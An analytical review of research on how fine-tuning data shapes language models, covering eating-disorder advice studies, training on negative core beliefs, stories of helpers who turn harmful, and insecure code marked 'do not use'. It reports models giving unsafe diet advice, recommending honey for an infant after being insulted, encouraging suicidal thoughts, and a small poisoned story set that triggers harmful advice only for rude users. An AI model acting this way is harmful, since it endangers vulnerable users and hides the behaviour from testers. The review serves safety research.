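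The researchers built 11,712 prompts, each joining a statement about the user to a request. The statement might express an everyday goal, such as eating well, or mention an eating disorder. The request might be ordinary, such as asking what to eat today, or risky, such as asking for a severely restrictive meal plan. The researchers could therefore change who seemed to be asking while keeping the request the same.

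A program classified 64 per cent of the answers as complete refusals, but refusal is an imperfect measure of safety. Some of the risky requests were for permission to do something plainly dangerous, and the program did not count a simple "no" as a refusal. A clinician specialising in eating disorders provided a better measure by judging 268 answers. The table shows how many the clinician judged unsafe.

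| What the prompt contained | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday goal, ordinary request | 1 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 7 of 23 |
| Everyday goal, risky request | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Eating disorder, ordinary request | 21 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 10 of 23 |
| Eating disorder, risky request | 15 of 22 | 0 of 22 | 9 of 23 |

Of the 268 answers, 115 (43 per cent) were unsafe. Pucci and colleagues write that only 44.7 per cent of the sample was safe, but that figure fits only the 208 answers that gave advice. Including the 60 complete refusals, all of which were rated safe, brings the safe share to 57 per cent. The only clinician is also one of the paper's authors, so a second opinion would be valuable.

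Qwen did worst when users mentioned an eating disorder and then asked an ordinary question. It never refused in this sample, and it may have given them much the same advice it would give anyone. Advice that is harmless for most people was unsafe for these users. A model that recommends restricting food to someone with anorexia is endorsing a harmful act, even if its wording resembles a health magazine's rather than a pro-eating-disorder forum's.

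Some answers began by recommending a doctor or dietitian and then gave the unsafe advice anyway. But the clinicians the researchers consulted didn't want models to refuse everything. They warned that just sending people to an institution's website may not help those who are isolated and looking for validation.

The "food noise" in the title normally means persistent, unwanted thoughts about food. The researchers measured it by searching the answers for words associated with dieting and healthy eating, and found such words in nearly all answers that complied with a request. But the word lists include "fresh", "vegetables", "salmon" and "sliced", and it would be difficult to suggest a meal without using any of the listed words. The counts can show that one model's answers mention food more than another's, but not that ordinary answers are harmful.

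### Is web text the cause?

Pucci and colleagues suggest that models may have learned unsafe advice from web pages that treat disordered eating as normal. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, either by examining the models' training data or by training models on different data. The unsafe advice could also come from mainstream diet advice, which is far more common online than posts promoting eating disorders, or from post-training that rewards a model for doing what the user asks.

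They also suggest that models better protect people with well-known disorders because those disorders appear more often in training data. If so, *more* text about eating disorders would make a model safer. Both suggestions could be right if models learn caution from clinical articles and the opposite from forums, but then the kind of text would matter more than the amount.

The refusal rates only partly fit the second suggestion. All three models refused least often when the user mentioned binge eating disorder, even though that term is not obscure. Gemma refused about as often for orthorexia (an obsession with healthy eating) as for anorexia, though fewer people have heard of orthorexia. Another possible explanation is that the models associate eating disorders with being thin.

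*Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such an association in three newer and larger models (Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6). The models answered 97 real questions from an online eating-disorder forum, presented alone or with a short biography of the user. Claude rated each answer for seven kinds of harm, giving 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high. The safety score is the total as a percentage of the maximum of 14, so an answer with five low ratings, one medium and one high would score 79 per cent. When the questions came with biographies, the models averaged between 68 and 83 per cent.

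The models were about 15 points safer when the biography gave a low body mass index than when it gave a high one. For Qwen, the difference was about 25 points. The models were also slightly safer for women than for men, and for White users than for Black or Asian users. Wang and colleagues say this is consistent with a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin, White women. A model could have learned this stereotype from almost any kind of text, including newspapers and medical writing.

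High-risk answers were about twice as common when the models saw only the question, even though forum posts often contain jargon that reveals a problem to anyone familiar with the jargon. Stating an eating disorder openly in the biography raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points. These scores may understate the risk, since Claude rated risk lower than a clinician did in 18 per cent of the judgements compared and higher in only 7 per cent.

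The models may have missed the meaning of the jargon, or the jargon may have made them more likely to answer as another member of the forum would. Asking the same questions in plain words would help distinguish these explanations. If the answers became safer without any new information about the user, the forum's way of speaking would be part of the problem.

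## Models trained on first-person reactions to everyday events

People who promote eating disorders and people who condemn them write about different things as well as from different points of view. A cleaner experiment would keep the events the same and change only the narrator's interpretation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *The Schema Coherence Inventory*. They trained copies of a model on how people with different beliefs about themselves reacted to ordinary events, such as a promotion at work or a friend who takes hours to reply, then tested how each copy reacted to new events. Another study from Wu's team, released in October 2026, applied the test to ten models and also varied who seemed to be speaking in the training text.

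### Core beliefs

The beliefs come from the work of Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who founded cognitive therapy. Beck thought that people's emotions depend on how they interpret events, and that they interpret them at three levels. *Measuring Cognitive Errors Using the Cognitive Distortions Scale (CDS)* gives the example of a man whose friend doesn't answer his greeting. His automatic thought, which is about this one situation, is that she doesn't care about him. That thought may come from an intermediate belief, in this case a rule that friends stop caring about people who let them down. The deepest level is his core belief that he is unlovable.

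*Cognitive-behavioral correlates of pupil control ideology* describes core beliefs as general and rigid, and automatic thoughts as specific. A man who believes he is unlovable will probably interpret a cancelled dinner the same way as the unanswered greeting. *A non-linear dynamical approach to belief revision in cognitive behavioral therapy* questions whether anyone has ever held an intermediate belief, another part of the scheme. The experiments don't depend on whether the whole scheme is right, because they only require that a person's reactions to different events follow a pattern.

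Wu and colleagues used six beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. The three negative beliefs are equally gloomy in tone but differ in content. In the researchers' example, someone learns that their team went out to dinner without them. A person who feels worthless thinks "I wasn't worth the extra chair", one who feels unlovable concludes that nobody wants them there, and one who feels incapable assumes they would have said something stupid.

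For each belief, GPT-4o wrote 343 short replies to the same situations and questions, so the six training sets had similar content but different framing. The researchers fine-tuned five open models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) on each set separately, producing 30 trained models.

Two features of the training make the results harder to generalize. The researchers first trained each model to talk like a person, using the client's side of counselling conversations, so the models had already moved away from the Assistant's voice before they were taught any belief. The researchers also added a loss term that rewarded a model for assigning a higher probability to a reply expressing the trained belief than to a reply with the same tone but a different belief. Ordinary fine-tuning on forum posts would not include this term.

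### A test in which the model writes nothing

The inventory contains 96 situations, twelve at each of eight levels. Some are directly about how people see themselves, and others are about their rules for living, automatic thoughts, feelings or actions. The rest are about what people notice and remember, how they explain events, and how they interpret good news that contradicts a negative belief.

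Each situation has six possible replies, one for each belief. The model never sees them as a list and never writes an answer. Instead, the researchers calculate how likely the model finds each reply, given the situation and the question:

score = (1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | situation, question, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the reply's n tokens

This score is the pretraining loss with the sign reversed, divided by the length of the reply so that long replies don't score lower merely because they are long. If one reply scores −2.1 and another −2.4, the model gives their tokens typical probabilities of about 12 and 9 per cent. The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice. A model that chose at random would pick the trained belief in one situation out of six (16.7 per cent).

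This method prevents refusals and unusable answers, which helps because models trained on some beliefs avoid answering multiple-choice questions more often than models trained on others. However, it can select a reply because its wording is common, whatever the situation. Before belief training, the five models chose some beliefs in 6 per cent of situations and others in 30 per cent.

Nine clinically trained raters, who saw one reply at a time, identified the belief each reply was meant to express in 79.5 per cent of cases and its tone in 97.7 per cent. Their mistakes were usually between two beliefs of the same tone, which a model must also tell apart to do well.

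### How far the beliefs spread

In the October study, all ten models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often after training, at levels of the inventory that the training had not covered. A model trained on what a person with a given belief thinks in the moment also favoured the way such a person would explain a success or remember a party.

*The Schema Coherence Inventory* reports similar results. All 30 trained models chose their belief more often than before belief training, and the average gain for each of the five models was between 12 and 23 points. These experiments separated training from testing less strictly, because the training questions resembled every level of the inventory to some extent. But only 4 of the 333 training prompts were closest to the questions about rules for living, and the average gain was still at least 11 points at every level.

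Copying from the training text explains part of the effect but not all of it. Wu and colleagues found that fewer than 2 per cent of the 576 replies shared even a five-word sequence with the training text. Seventeen of the 96 situations closely resembled a training situation, but the gain was no smaller on the other 79. However, in the main model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, the trained belief gained about 31 points on the half of the situations where the model's replies were most like the training text and 16 points on the other half.

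*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* gives another reason to doubt that copied wording is the whole explanation. Models read a situation with four possible reactions and learned to output only the number of a withdrawn or self-blaming one, so training never rewarded them for writing a gloomy sentence. But when they later completed the phrase "I feel", the most likely next words changed from ones like "grateful" and "excited" to ones like "tired" and "sad".

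### Belief or bad mood?

The copies of the main model chose the reply expressing the trained belief in 40 per cent of situations, more than a change in tone alone would explain. A model that had only become gloomier would choose negative replies more often, and a third of those would express the trained belief by chance. The copies chose a reply with the right tone in 74 per cent of situations, so with no preference among the three beliefs of that tone, they would have chosen the trained one in 0.74 × 1/3 ≈ 25 per cent.

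This calculation doesn't settle the matter, because a generally negative model might still choose one negative belief more often than others. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the main model on replies that expressed distress about circumstances without judging the speaker's worth, likeability or ability. The table shows the percentage of times it chose each negative belief, compared with models trained on that belief.

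| Belief | Before training | Trained on distress alone | Trained on the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 10 | 25 | 38 |
| Unlovable | 13 | 15 | 27 |
| Incapable | 23 | 20 | 47 |

Training on distress alone made the model more likely to choose "worthless", and this effect accounts for more than half of the rise produced by training on that belief. It accounts for almost none of the rise for the other two beliefs. Across all five models, training on a belief raised the choice of that belief by about 18 points more than training on other beliefs of the same tone did. The models had clearly learned something more specific than a gloomy tone, though the extra term in the loss directly rewarded this distinction.

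The study of withdrawn choices also had a mixed result when it controlled for mood. A version of Qwen trained on depressive choices gave depressive answers on a standard questionnaire with a probability of 0.88, compared with 0.13 after training on healthy choices. The probability was 0.82 after training on merely negative choices. The two models differed more on a paranoia questionnaire, where the merely negative model scored 0.66 and the depressive one 0.26.

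A check in the October study provides stronger evidence against a learned belief. Training may have made a certain kind of sentence more likely after any text, even text unrelated to the event. To control for this, the study subtracted each reply's likelihood after a neutral opening. The shift then fell to 6.1 points and no longer depended on which belief had been trained. Much of the main effect therefore seems to be a general tendency to speak like the narrator rather than a new way of interpreting particular events.

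Wu and colleagues also had their belief-trained models answer the inventory's questions in their own words. Three other models judged that 62 per cent of the answers expressed the trained belief. That figure is rough, because the judges identified the right belief in only 57 per cent of replies whose belief was known. They were much better at recognising tone, and they judged that 94 per cent of the answers had the tone of the trained belief.

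### The same sentences from different speakers

The October study's most useful experiment for training data presented the same sentences in four ways: as the model's own replies, as somebody else's thoughts, as entries in a thought record, and as examples on a worksheet. A thought record is a form on which a patient in cognitive therapy writes down a thought to examine it. The table shows how much more often Llama-3.1-8B chose the trained belief after training on each version, and expresses that increase as a share of the increase produced by the model's own replies.

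| Presentation | Shift in percentage points | Share of the largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 100% |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 | 75% |
| Thought record | 13.8 | 63% |
| Worksheet examples | 11.2 | 51% |

The researchers attribute the difference to the model's role as speaker rather than to grammatical person. A sentence such as "I wasn't worth the extra chair" contains "I" in every version, so the pronoun cannot explain why the shift falls by half. The versions differ in whether "I" refers to the model or to someone whose thoughts the text reports. The experiments with story characters described earlier also count against the pronoun explanation, because the Assistant picked up habits from characters other than itself.

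This result bears on the distinction between using words and mentioning them. The worksheet mentions the sentence about the chair so that readers can recognise a kind of thought, and a human reader would easily understand that they aren't meant to agree with it. Yet the model moved half as far towards the belief as it did when the sentence was its own reply. One reason is that reducing the training loss requires much the same adjustment whether the predicted words are in a quotation or an answer. The surrounding text can teach the model when such a sentence is appropriate, but the model evidently learned this only partly here.

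Therapeutic framing did worse than one might have expected. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes how therapists help patients identify an automatic thought, work out how it is distorted, challenge it with evidence and then rebut it. A thought record implies that the thought may be mistaken, but it may not yet contain a rebuttal. Presenting a despairing sentence as therapeutic material is a weaker intervention than answering it. The figures also don't show that worksheets are safer than thought records, because the gap between them is only 2.6 points on the inventory and a single trained model's score has a standard error of about 5.

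Format could also explain the smaller shifts. In the inventory, the model reads a situation and a question and is scored on its first-person reply. The training text has the same form when the sentences are the model's own replies, but a worksheet looks quite different. The model might have learned the belief equally well from the worksheet but tied it to that format. Putting the inventory's questions on a worksheet could test this. If the shift rose to about 22 points there, the format would explain the gap better than the speaker would.

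Either explanation would give developers a reason to avoid presenting harmful accounts as a model's own replies. Chu and colleagues presented the tweets from eating-disorder communities in roughly this way, as answers to instructions. Their models may therefore have adopted the communities' attitudes more strongly than if the same tweets had been presented as other people's words.

A forum post in pretraining is closer to another person's thoughts, but the 75 per cent figure doesn't apply to pretraining because a base model has no replies of its own. The experiment supports the more limited conclusion that, in fine-tuning, labelling text as someone else's words or as a therapy exercise weakens its effect on the model, but a substantial part of the effect remains.

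### More uncertainty and less advice to seek help

Outside the inventory, the October study found that trained models gave three to six times as many "I don't know" answers. This fits a narrator who feels incapable, but people say "I don't know" more readily than chatbots do, so a more human way of talking might be enough to explain it. Such answers may also still be rare, since a rise from 1% to 5% would be a fivefold increase.

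The models gave almost no broadly malicious answers, which is an important difference from emergent misalignment. A person who feels worthless isn't usually hostile to others, and the training text contained nothing like the concealed harm in insecure code. The models seem to have learned attitudes that fit the narrator rather than becoming worse in every respect.

The most worrying finding was that two models suggested help to distressed users less often, by 33 and 23 percentage points, after training on neutral human replies that expressed no negative beliefs. In these replies, as in the other training sets, the model spoke as an ordinary person.

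The two-voice formula shows how large a change this could be. Suppose the Assistant suggests help to a distressed user 90 per cent of the time and an ordinary person 10 per cent of the time (both numbers are invented). If training changes only which voice answers, a drop of 33 percentage points requires the ordinary person's weight to rise by 0.33 / 0.80, or about 0.41. A drop of 23 points requires a rise of about 0.29. A smaller difference between the voices would require a larger rise.

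Other experiments make this explanation plausible. The researchers who fine-tuned models on withdrawn and suspicious choices also told Qwen to act paranoid without fine-tuning it. It kept reminding the user that it was an AI and often ended by urging them to get professional help. The models fine-tuned on suspicious choices gave paranoid answers without the reminders or the advice. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which Llama 3.3 drifted away from the Assistant's manner as a simulated user grew more distressed, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's internal activity close to the Assistant's normal range reduced such responses.

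Leaving out a suggestion to seek help could harm someone, even though it isn't an endorsement. Guidelines for journalists recommend including sources of help, and an Assistant that stops offering them has become less safe, even if the rest of what it says is kind. A filter that searches the training data for dangerous statements would miss the neutral replies that cause this change, because they contain no such statements. Only tests of released chatbots can show how often they suggest help.

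### From mild beliefs to accounts of self-harm

An account of self-harm describes an act and may also express the writer's belief that they are worthless. Wu's team trained models only on beliefs. Their results make it more likely that a model fine-tuned on such accounts would adopt the writer's view of themselves, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would recommend self-harm. The inventory measures the model's own reactions, so a model can score high without calling a user worthless. The eating-disorder experiment showed the same gap between describing oneself and advising others.

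Real posts are also less uniform than GPT-4o's replies. A forum includes people who feel worthless, unlovable or incapable, and others who are recovering or giving advice. Wu and colleagues tested a simple version of this by mixing replies that expressed different negative beliefs in one training set. Models trained on five such mixtures chose negative replies in 73 per cent of situations, compared with 48 per cent for untrained models, but none developed a clear preference for one negative belief. Fine-tuning on a mixed collection of distressed posts might therefore teach a model general negativity more readily than any one writer's beliefs.

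One model in the study, Eeyore, had learned from material closer to real accounts. It is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had fine-tuned on 3,209 conversations related to depression so that it could play patients for training purposes. Wu and colleagues gave Eeyore and the original Llama the same descriptions of patients, each with a core belief. Judges found that Eeyore's written answers expressed the patient's belief 10 to 20 points less often than Llama's. But Eeyore's answers were typically six words long, compared with 68 for Llama's, so the judges had less text to assess, and the difference in likelihood scores was at most 5 points. There was no sign that the depression conversations had made the model better at taking on such a belief. Both models were playing patients, so this comparison doesn't show how either would answer as the Assistant.

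Fine-tuning on a few hundred replies is also a poor guide to the effect of pretraining on millions of accounts, which could be larger or smaller. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their inventory would work on beliefs a model acquired in pretraining.

More severe material could strengthen the effect, because an account of self-harm often connects a belief to an act that brings relief. It could also weaken the effect, because developers train models especially hard to respond carefully to self-harm, and a small shift in attitude might not overcome that training. The October study doesn't show which is more likely, since none of its training text described a harmful act.

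Inspecting training data is not a reliable substitute for testing the trained model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary-looking data sets that cause unexpected behaviour, including recommendations of self-harm. Machine-learning researchers correctly predicted the effect in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

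## A model trained on stories about helpers who turn harmful

In the last two sections, models learned to write as people who describe themselves, but many accounts of harm are about somebody else, and the writer may never say what they think of the events. *Story Imprinting* tests whether the Assistant picks up habits and tastes from characters in stories. The characters are all human. The researchers tested the models in ordinary conversations on subjects the stories didn't cover.

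### Writing the stories

A language model wrote each story in two steps. It first wrote a conversation in which one person asks for help with an everyday task, such as planning a trip, and another person helps. It then turned the conversation into a short story by adding third-person narration.

In the harmless stories, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the others, the person asking for help suddenly becomes abusive. The helper stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The narrator doesn't comment on the change. The researchers also excluded insults that mention robots or machines, so nothing in the stories suggests a chatbot.

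They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these stories. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the Assistant replies with the full story. The user never mentions that the helper will do anything wrong.

For the test, another model played a user who wanted advice over five turns. The twelve subjects included a child's fever, a mortgage and a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The training stories contained no medical, financial or legal advice. The user either stayed polite or insulted the Assistant once, partway through. The researchers didn't tell the model playing the user what they were looking for, so it had no reason to coax bad advice out of the Assistant.

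### Harmful advice after an insult

The table shows how often the Assistant gave harmful advice. An unmodified GPT-4.1 judged 720 conversations of each kind for each trained model.

| Stories used in fine-tuning | Polite user | Rude user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 harmless | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5,900 harmless and 100 with harmful advice | 0% | 16% |

The 100 stories made up less than 2 per cent of the training set. The model also learned from them when to give harmful advice, since it never gave any to a polite user. A developer who tested the model only with polite users would have missed the problem.

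The 16 per cent may not all come from imitating the characters. A model that tends to please users may treat an insult as a rejection of its advice and take back a sensible warning to satisfy an angry user. Kimi-K2.6, a second model in the study, sometimes did this even without any harmful stories in its training.

The researchers therefore ran another test with fixed messages, in which the insult was unrelated to the advice. In one scenario, the user mentions having an eight-month-old son and later asks whether to stir banana or honey into his porridge. Honey can cause botulism in babies, but the user doesn't seem to prefer either answer, so recommending honey wouldn't please the user. After an insult, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 2,000 harmful stories recommended the unsafe option in 8 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario. A version trained on 100 stories almost never did.

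The model trained on 2,000 stories had clearly learned to do more than give in. The evidence is weaker for the model trained on 100, and some of its 16 per cent may well be appeasement. The fixed test is also harder to fail, because a choice between banana and honey leaves little room for subtly bad advice. Kimi-K2.6 did recommend unsafe options in 3 to 22 per cent of cases after training on 100 harmful stories. But a version trained only on harmless stories reached 13 per cent in one of the four scenarios, so rates in the lower part of that range are weak evidence that the harmful stories had an effect.

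### A preference that nobody states

In another experiment, the helpers always give good advice, and only the narration shows how they feel about the task. Some stories are about spreadsheets and others are about comforting someone after a loss. The narrator describes a helper who likes spreadsheets as reaching for the keyboard like a pianist finding the home keys, and one who dislikes them as pausing mid-keystroke, as if the air had thickened. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers discarded any in which either model found that the narrator had stated the preference directly.

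The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task by answering with a single letter. Kimi-K2.6 chose the spreadsheet 36 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 43 per cent after training on stories with neutral narration. After stories in which the helper's body language suggested that it liked spreadsheets and disliked comforting people, the model chose the spreadsheet 66 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent after stories with the opposite body language.

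The preference also spread to tasks that were not in the stories. The model trained on helpers who liked spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over finding someone a comforting novel or film 61 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the model trained on helpers who disliked spreadsheets. In GPT-4.1, only the liking clearly carried over. It chose spreadsheets 67 per cent of the time after the favourable stories, up from 24 per cent, and 19 per cent of the time after the unfavourable ones, but neutral stories also lowered the rate substantially.

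This experiment separates content from framing better than most described so far, because the researchers took the conversations from one pool and varied only the narration around them. It suggests that a model can learn an attitude from a text that never states it. A collection of drug stories might therefore keep much of its framing even after every sentence that recommends a drug is removed.

The result for emotional support is a little worrying in itself. Every helper in the stories comforted people well, but reluctant body language made the model prefer that work less often, in 34 per cent of choices instead of 57. The researchers measured only the model's stated preferences, so we don't know whether it also became worse at comforting people.

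### The affinity effect

The researchers next asked which characters influence the Assistant most. They gave two kinds of character different habits and trained one model on both. In half of the stories, the other person forbids something, such as a particular ingredient or tool. From then on, a helpful character keeps bringing up facts about bees, while a dismissive character keeps bringing up crows. Because the habits are deliberately pointless, if the Assistant starts talking about bees after a user says "whatever you do, don't suggest lasagna", it almost certainly learned this from the helpful characters. The researchers also trained models with the two animals swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

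Each training set contained 4,000 stories about each kind of character. Kimi-K2.6 adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that the Assistant takes up more of the habits of characters who resemble it.

The gap was smallest when the other character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it. The Assistant adopted the helper's habit in about 30 per cent of conversations and the help-seeker's in about 20 per cent. It also adopted the habits of helpful characters more often than those of characters who were sarcastic, who gave harmful advice, or who worked through the problem as an equal. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern at lower rates. The pattern also held when the two habits were speaking like a pirate and speaking like Shakespeare.

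Changing only a character's manner is difficult. A dismissive character also gives shorter answers and less advice, for example, and either could affect the results. The researchers avoided this in an experiment with universities. They wrote stories with a blank for the university named on a helper's mug or sweatshirt, then filled in the names after writing the stories. The Assistant adopted the habits of helpers from places like Yale in 49.6 per cent of conversations and those of helpers from places like Wichita State in 21.7 per cent.

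The same method also changed the Assistant's opinions. In these stories, characters argue either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive now. When the characters from elite universities argued for future generations, GPT-4.1 sided with future generations in 55 per cent of its free-form answers. It did so in 21 per cent when those characters argued for people alive now, and in 28 per cent when the researchers assigned the universities at random.

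The researchers also had a user ask the model which of two charities to donate to, the closest the paper comes to measuring endorsement. Before any fine-tuning, the model favoured the future-focused charity 16 per cent of the time. This rose to 72 per cent after the first set of stories and 45 per cent after the second, but it also rose to 69 per cent after the stories with random universities, which presented both sides equally. Most of the change therefore didn't depend on which characters held which view, and the paper doesn't explain why the balanced stories had such a large effect.

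### Asking for another persona

A habit that rarely appears in the Assistant's answers may still be in the model. When a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) made the trained models dismissive, they tended to bring up the dismissive characters' animal instead of the helpful characters'. A sarcastic prompt likewise brought out the sarcastic characters' habit. Prompts for a saboteur or an equal had weaker effects and mainly suppressed the helpful characters' habit.

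In one set of stories, the rival character was helpful but sarcastic, wrote numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. As the researchers added these features to the system prompt, the rival's habit gradually became more common and the ordinary helper's became less common. Every pair of features they tried was enough to make the rival's habit more common than the helper's.

Under the two-voice formula, training taught each voice its own habit, and the system prompt changed which voice answered. Evaluating the Assistant only in its usual manner would therefore understate what the model had learned. Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures move models away from that manner even without an instruction to play a role. If a model has learned harmful habits from characters unlike the Assistant, those habits seem most likely to appear in conversations with people in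 distress.

### From story characters to people who describe harm

Nobody has tested the affinity effect on accounts of drug use, self-harm or eating disorders, so what follows is inference. Most people who write such accounts have more in common with the person seeking help than with the helper, since they describe their own trouble and often want advice or company. The experiments therefore suggest that the Assistant would take on their attitudes less readily than a helper's, but not that it would ignore them, since a help-seeker's habit still appeared about two thirds as often as a helper's.

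That ratio is a poor guide to the size of the effect for real narrators. The help-seekers in the stories are graduate students with technical questions, polite if sometimes impatient. Someone writing in the middle of a crisis is probably further from the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues mapped traits instead of roles, "calm" and "methodical" lay towards the Assistant's end of the main axis, and "bitter" and "mercurial" towards the other.

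The writer of a calm, knowledgeable guide to taking a drug answers questions, organises the information and seems to care about the reader, much as the Assistant does. If the writer also assumes that the drug is worth taking, the affinity effect should make that attitude carry over to the Assistant more strongly than it would from a rambling personal story. The body-language experiment suggests that it might carry over even if the writer never recommends the drug. Such guides can also contain good safety advice, and their caution should carry over for the same reason.

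The researchers also trained a base model on the stories and prompted it to continue a dialogue as Fred, an annoyed friend who would rather be watching television. Fred took up the habits of dismissive and sarcastic characters more than those of helpful ones. But when the choice was between a helper and a help-seeker, Fred still favoured the helper's habit. The role of answering questions therefore seems to matter, as well as the character's manner. An experienced forum user who replies to a newcomer has that role. This is a second reason, besides the question-and-answer form discussed earlier, to worry more about replies than about the posts they answer.

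Tone could even give harmful views an advantage. If the Assistant learns more from polite and helpful characters, a model trained on Twitter's eating-disorder communities might learn more from affectionate replies from people who promote the disorders than from their critics' insults. The low screening score of the model trained on the critics' posts isn't evidence against this, because that experiment included no replies and trained each model on only one community.

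All of these predictions depend on the effect persisting in more realistic training. In most of the experiments, the Assistant wrote the stories in answer to a user's request, and the model learned by predicting the Assistant's words. That is closer to training a model on its own replies than on other people's writing, and Wu and colleagues found that replies had the larger effect. This problem doesn't apply to the base model, which learned from the stories as plain documents and still favoured the habits of helpful characters when prompted to act as a helpful assistant. However, the transfer was substantially weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining.

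The stories are also far more uniform than what people write on the web. Thousands of helpers react to the same event in the same way, whereas people who write about drugs often disagree. But the web has far more of these accounts, written over decades, and their volume might offset the weaker signal. A fine-tuning experiment can't show whether it would.

### Is the Assistant a selected persona?

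The affinity effect bears on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training picks the Assistant from the characters learned in pretraining. On this view, training the Assistant to say something counts as evidence about what sort of character it is. In its strictest form, which they think is probably too strong, fine-tuning works like an update of probabilities by Bayes' rule:

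P(character | example) ∝ P(example | character) × P(character)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that a model starts with a probability of 0.01 that the Assistant is malicious and 0.99 that it is honest. Suppose also that a malicious programmer would slip a security hole into a piece of code half the time and an honest one 2 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented. After a single example of insecure code, the probability that the Assistant is malicious becomes

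(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.20,

and after a second it is about 0.86. A few examples from one narrow task can thus change the whole character, which is how Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment.

The same rule explains why the reason for an answer matters. If the user asks for insecure code, an honest programmer will write it too, so the example is weak evidence about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act, not to bully. By the same reasoning, a requested story about two people should hardly affect the Assistant. Repeatedly inventing vengeful helpers when the user asked only for a story might still be evidence of a malicious character, but that can't explain the bees, since honest and malicious storytellers are about equally likely to write about them.

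The model also has no obvious character to select. Pretraining text is unlikely to contain many helpful people who start talking about bees whenever someone forbids something. After fine-tuning, the Assistant usually still identified itself as an AI and helped the user, but it had one new habit. This looks more like a change to the existing character than a switch to another one.

The researchers propose a different explanation. When a character in a story forbids something, the model enters a certain internal state, and training teaches it to follow that state with facts about bees. If the model's state is similar enough when someone forbids something in a chat, it will produce the same facts there. The similarity depends on how the speaker has behaved up to that point, so a helpful character resembles the Assistant more than a dismissive one does. Whether the speaker is human or an AI seems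 to matter less. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs affected the model's chat responses no more than stories about people did, although stories about well-behaved AIs have influenced models in other research.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't say how to measure the similarity, so it can fit almost any pattern of transfer after the fact. Its best support is the experiment in which they added features one at a time, because the explanation predicts a gradual shift and the results mostly showed one.

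Other evidence suggests that the Assistant does come largely from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors in copies of a model saved during pretraining. These vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Vectors from early copies still changed how strongly the finished chat model expressed those traits. Lu and colleagues also found their Assistant axis in base models, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. If a model represents the Assistant much as it represents a consultant, it could easily apply what it learns about consultants in stories to the Assistant.

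The findings fit together if pretraining supplies the traits and later training can attach new behaviour to them. This explanation rules out the strict version of the selection view, in which fine-tuning only changes how much weight each existing character gets. It doesn't rule out the looser version that Marks and colleagues defend, since they allow post-training to refine the Assistant and say they are unsure how complete their account is. The idea in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers fits the findings at least as well.

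This makes it more likely that training on accounts of harm would change the clinician's own answers in the two-voice example, as well as how often the narrator speaks. A clinician is also a calm and knowledgeable helper, so if training has attached an attitude to helpers in general, telling the model to answer as a clinician would probably not remove it.

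## A model trained on examples marked "do not use"

The narrators of the stories about helpers never said what they thought of the harmful advice. A developer who wants to keep accounts of harm in the training data could supply that judgement by attaching a warning to each one. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from models trained on insecure code or invented facts.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on training sets that differed in whether and how they presented insecure code, which runs normally but leaves an opening for attackers. One set presented the code plainly, as if it were correct. Another marked it with comments such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE", in text about what to avoid. A third described the same weaknesses in prose without showing the code, and a fourth mentioned them only in passing,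 for example in fiction about hackers. A fifth contained only secure code. Clean code made up most of every set.

Enkhbayar then asked each model for ordinary functions, such as database queries and logins, and counted the outputs that contained insecure code. The intervals in the table were calculated for this report, assuming 30 outputs per model.

| Training text | Insecure code | 95% confidence interval | Warning text in output |
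|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 7–34% | 0% |
| Insecure code, shown plainly | 83.3% | 66–93% | 0% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 59–88% | 100% |
| Prose without code | 33.3% | 19–51% | 12% |
| Mentions in passing | 23.3% | 12–41% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 3–26% | 0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that warnings give "essentially no protection".

### How strong is the comparison?

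The paper doesn't give the number of outputs, so 30 is an inference from the six rates for insecure code, which are all multiples of one thirtieth (25/30, 23/30 and so on). Sixty outputs would also fit, but only if all six counts happened to be even, which has about a 1 in 64 chance. The 12 per cent in the last column doesn't match any multiple of one thirtieth, so it may come from a different set of outputs.

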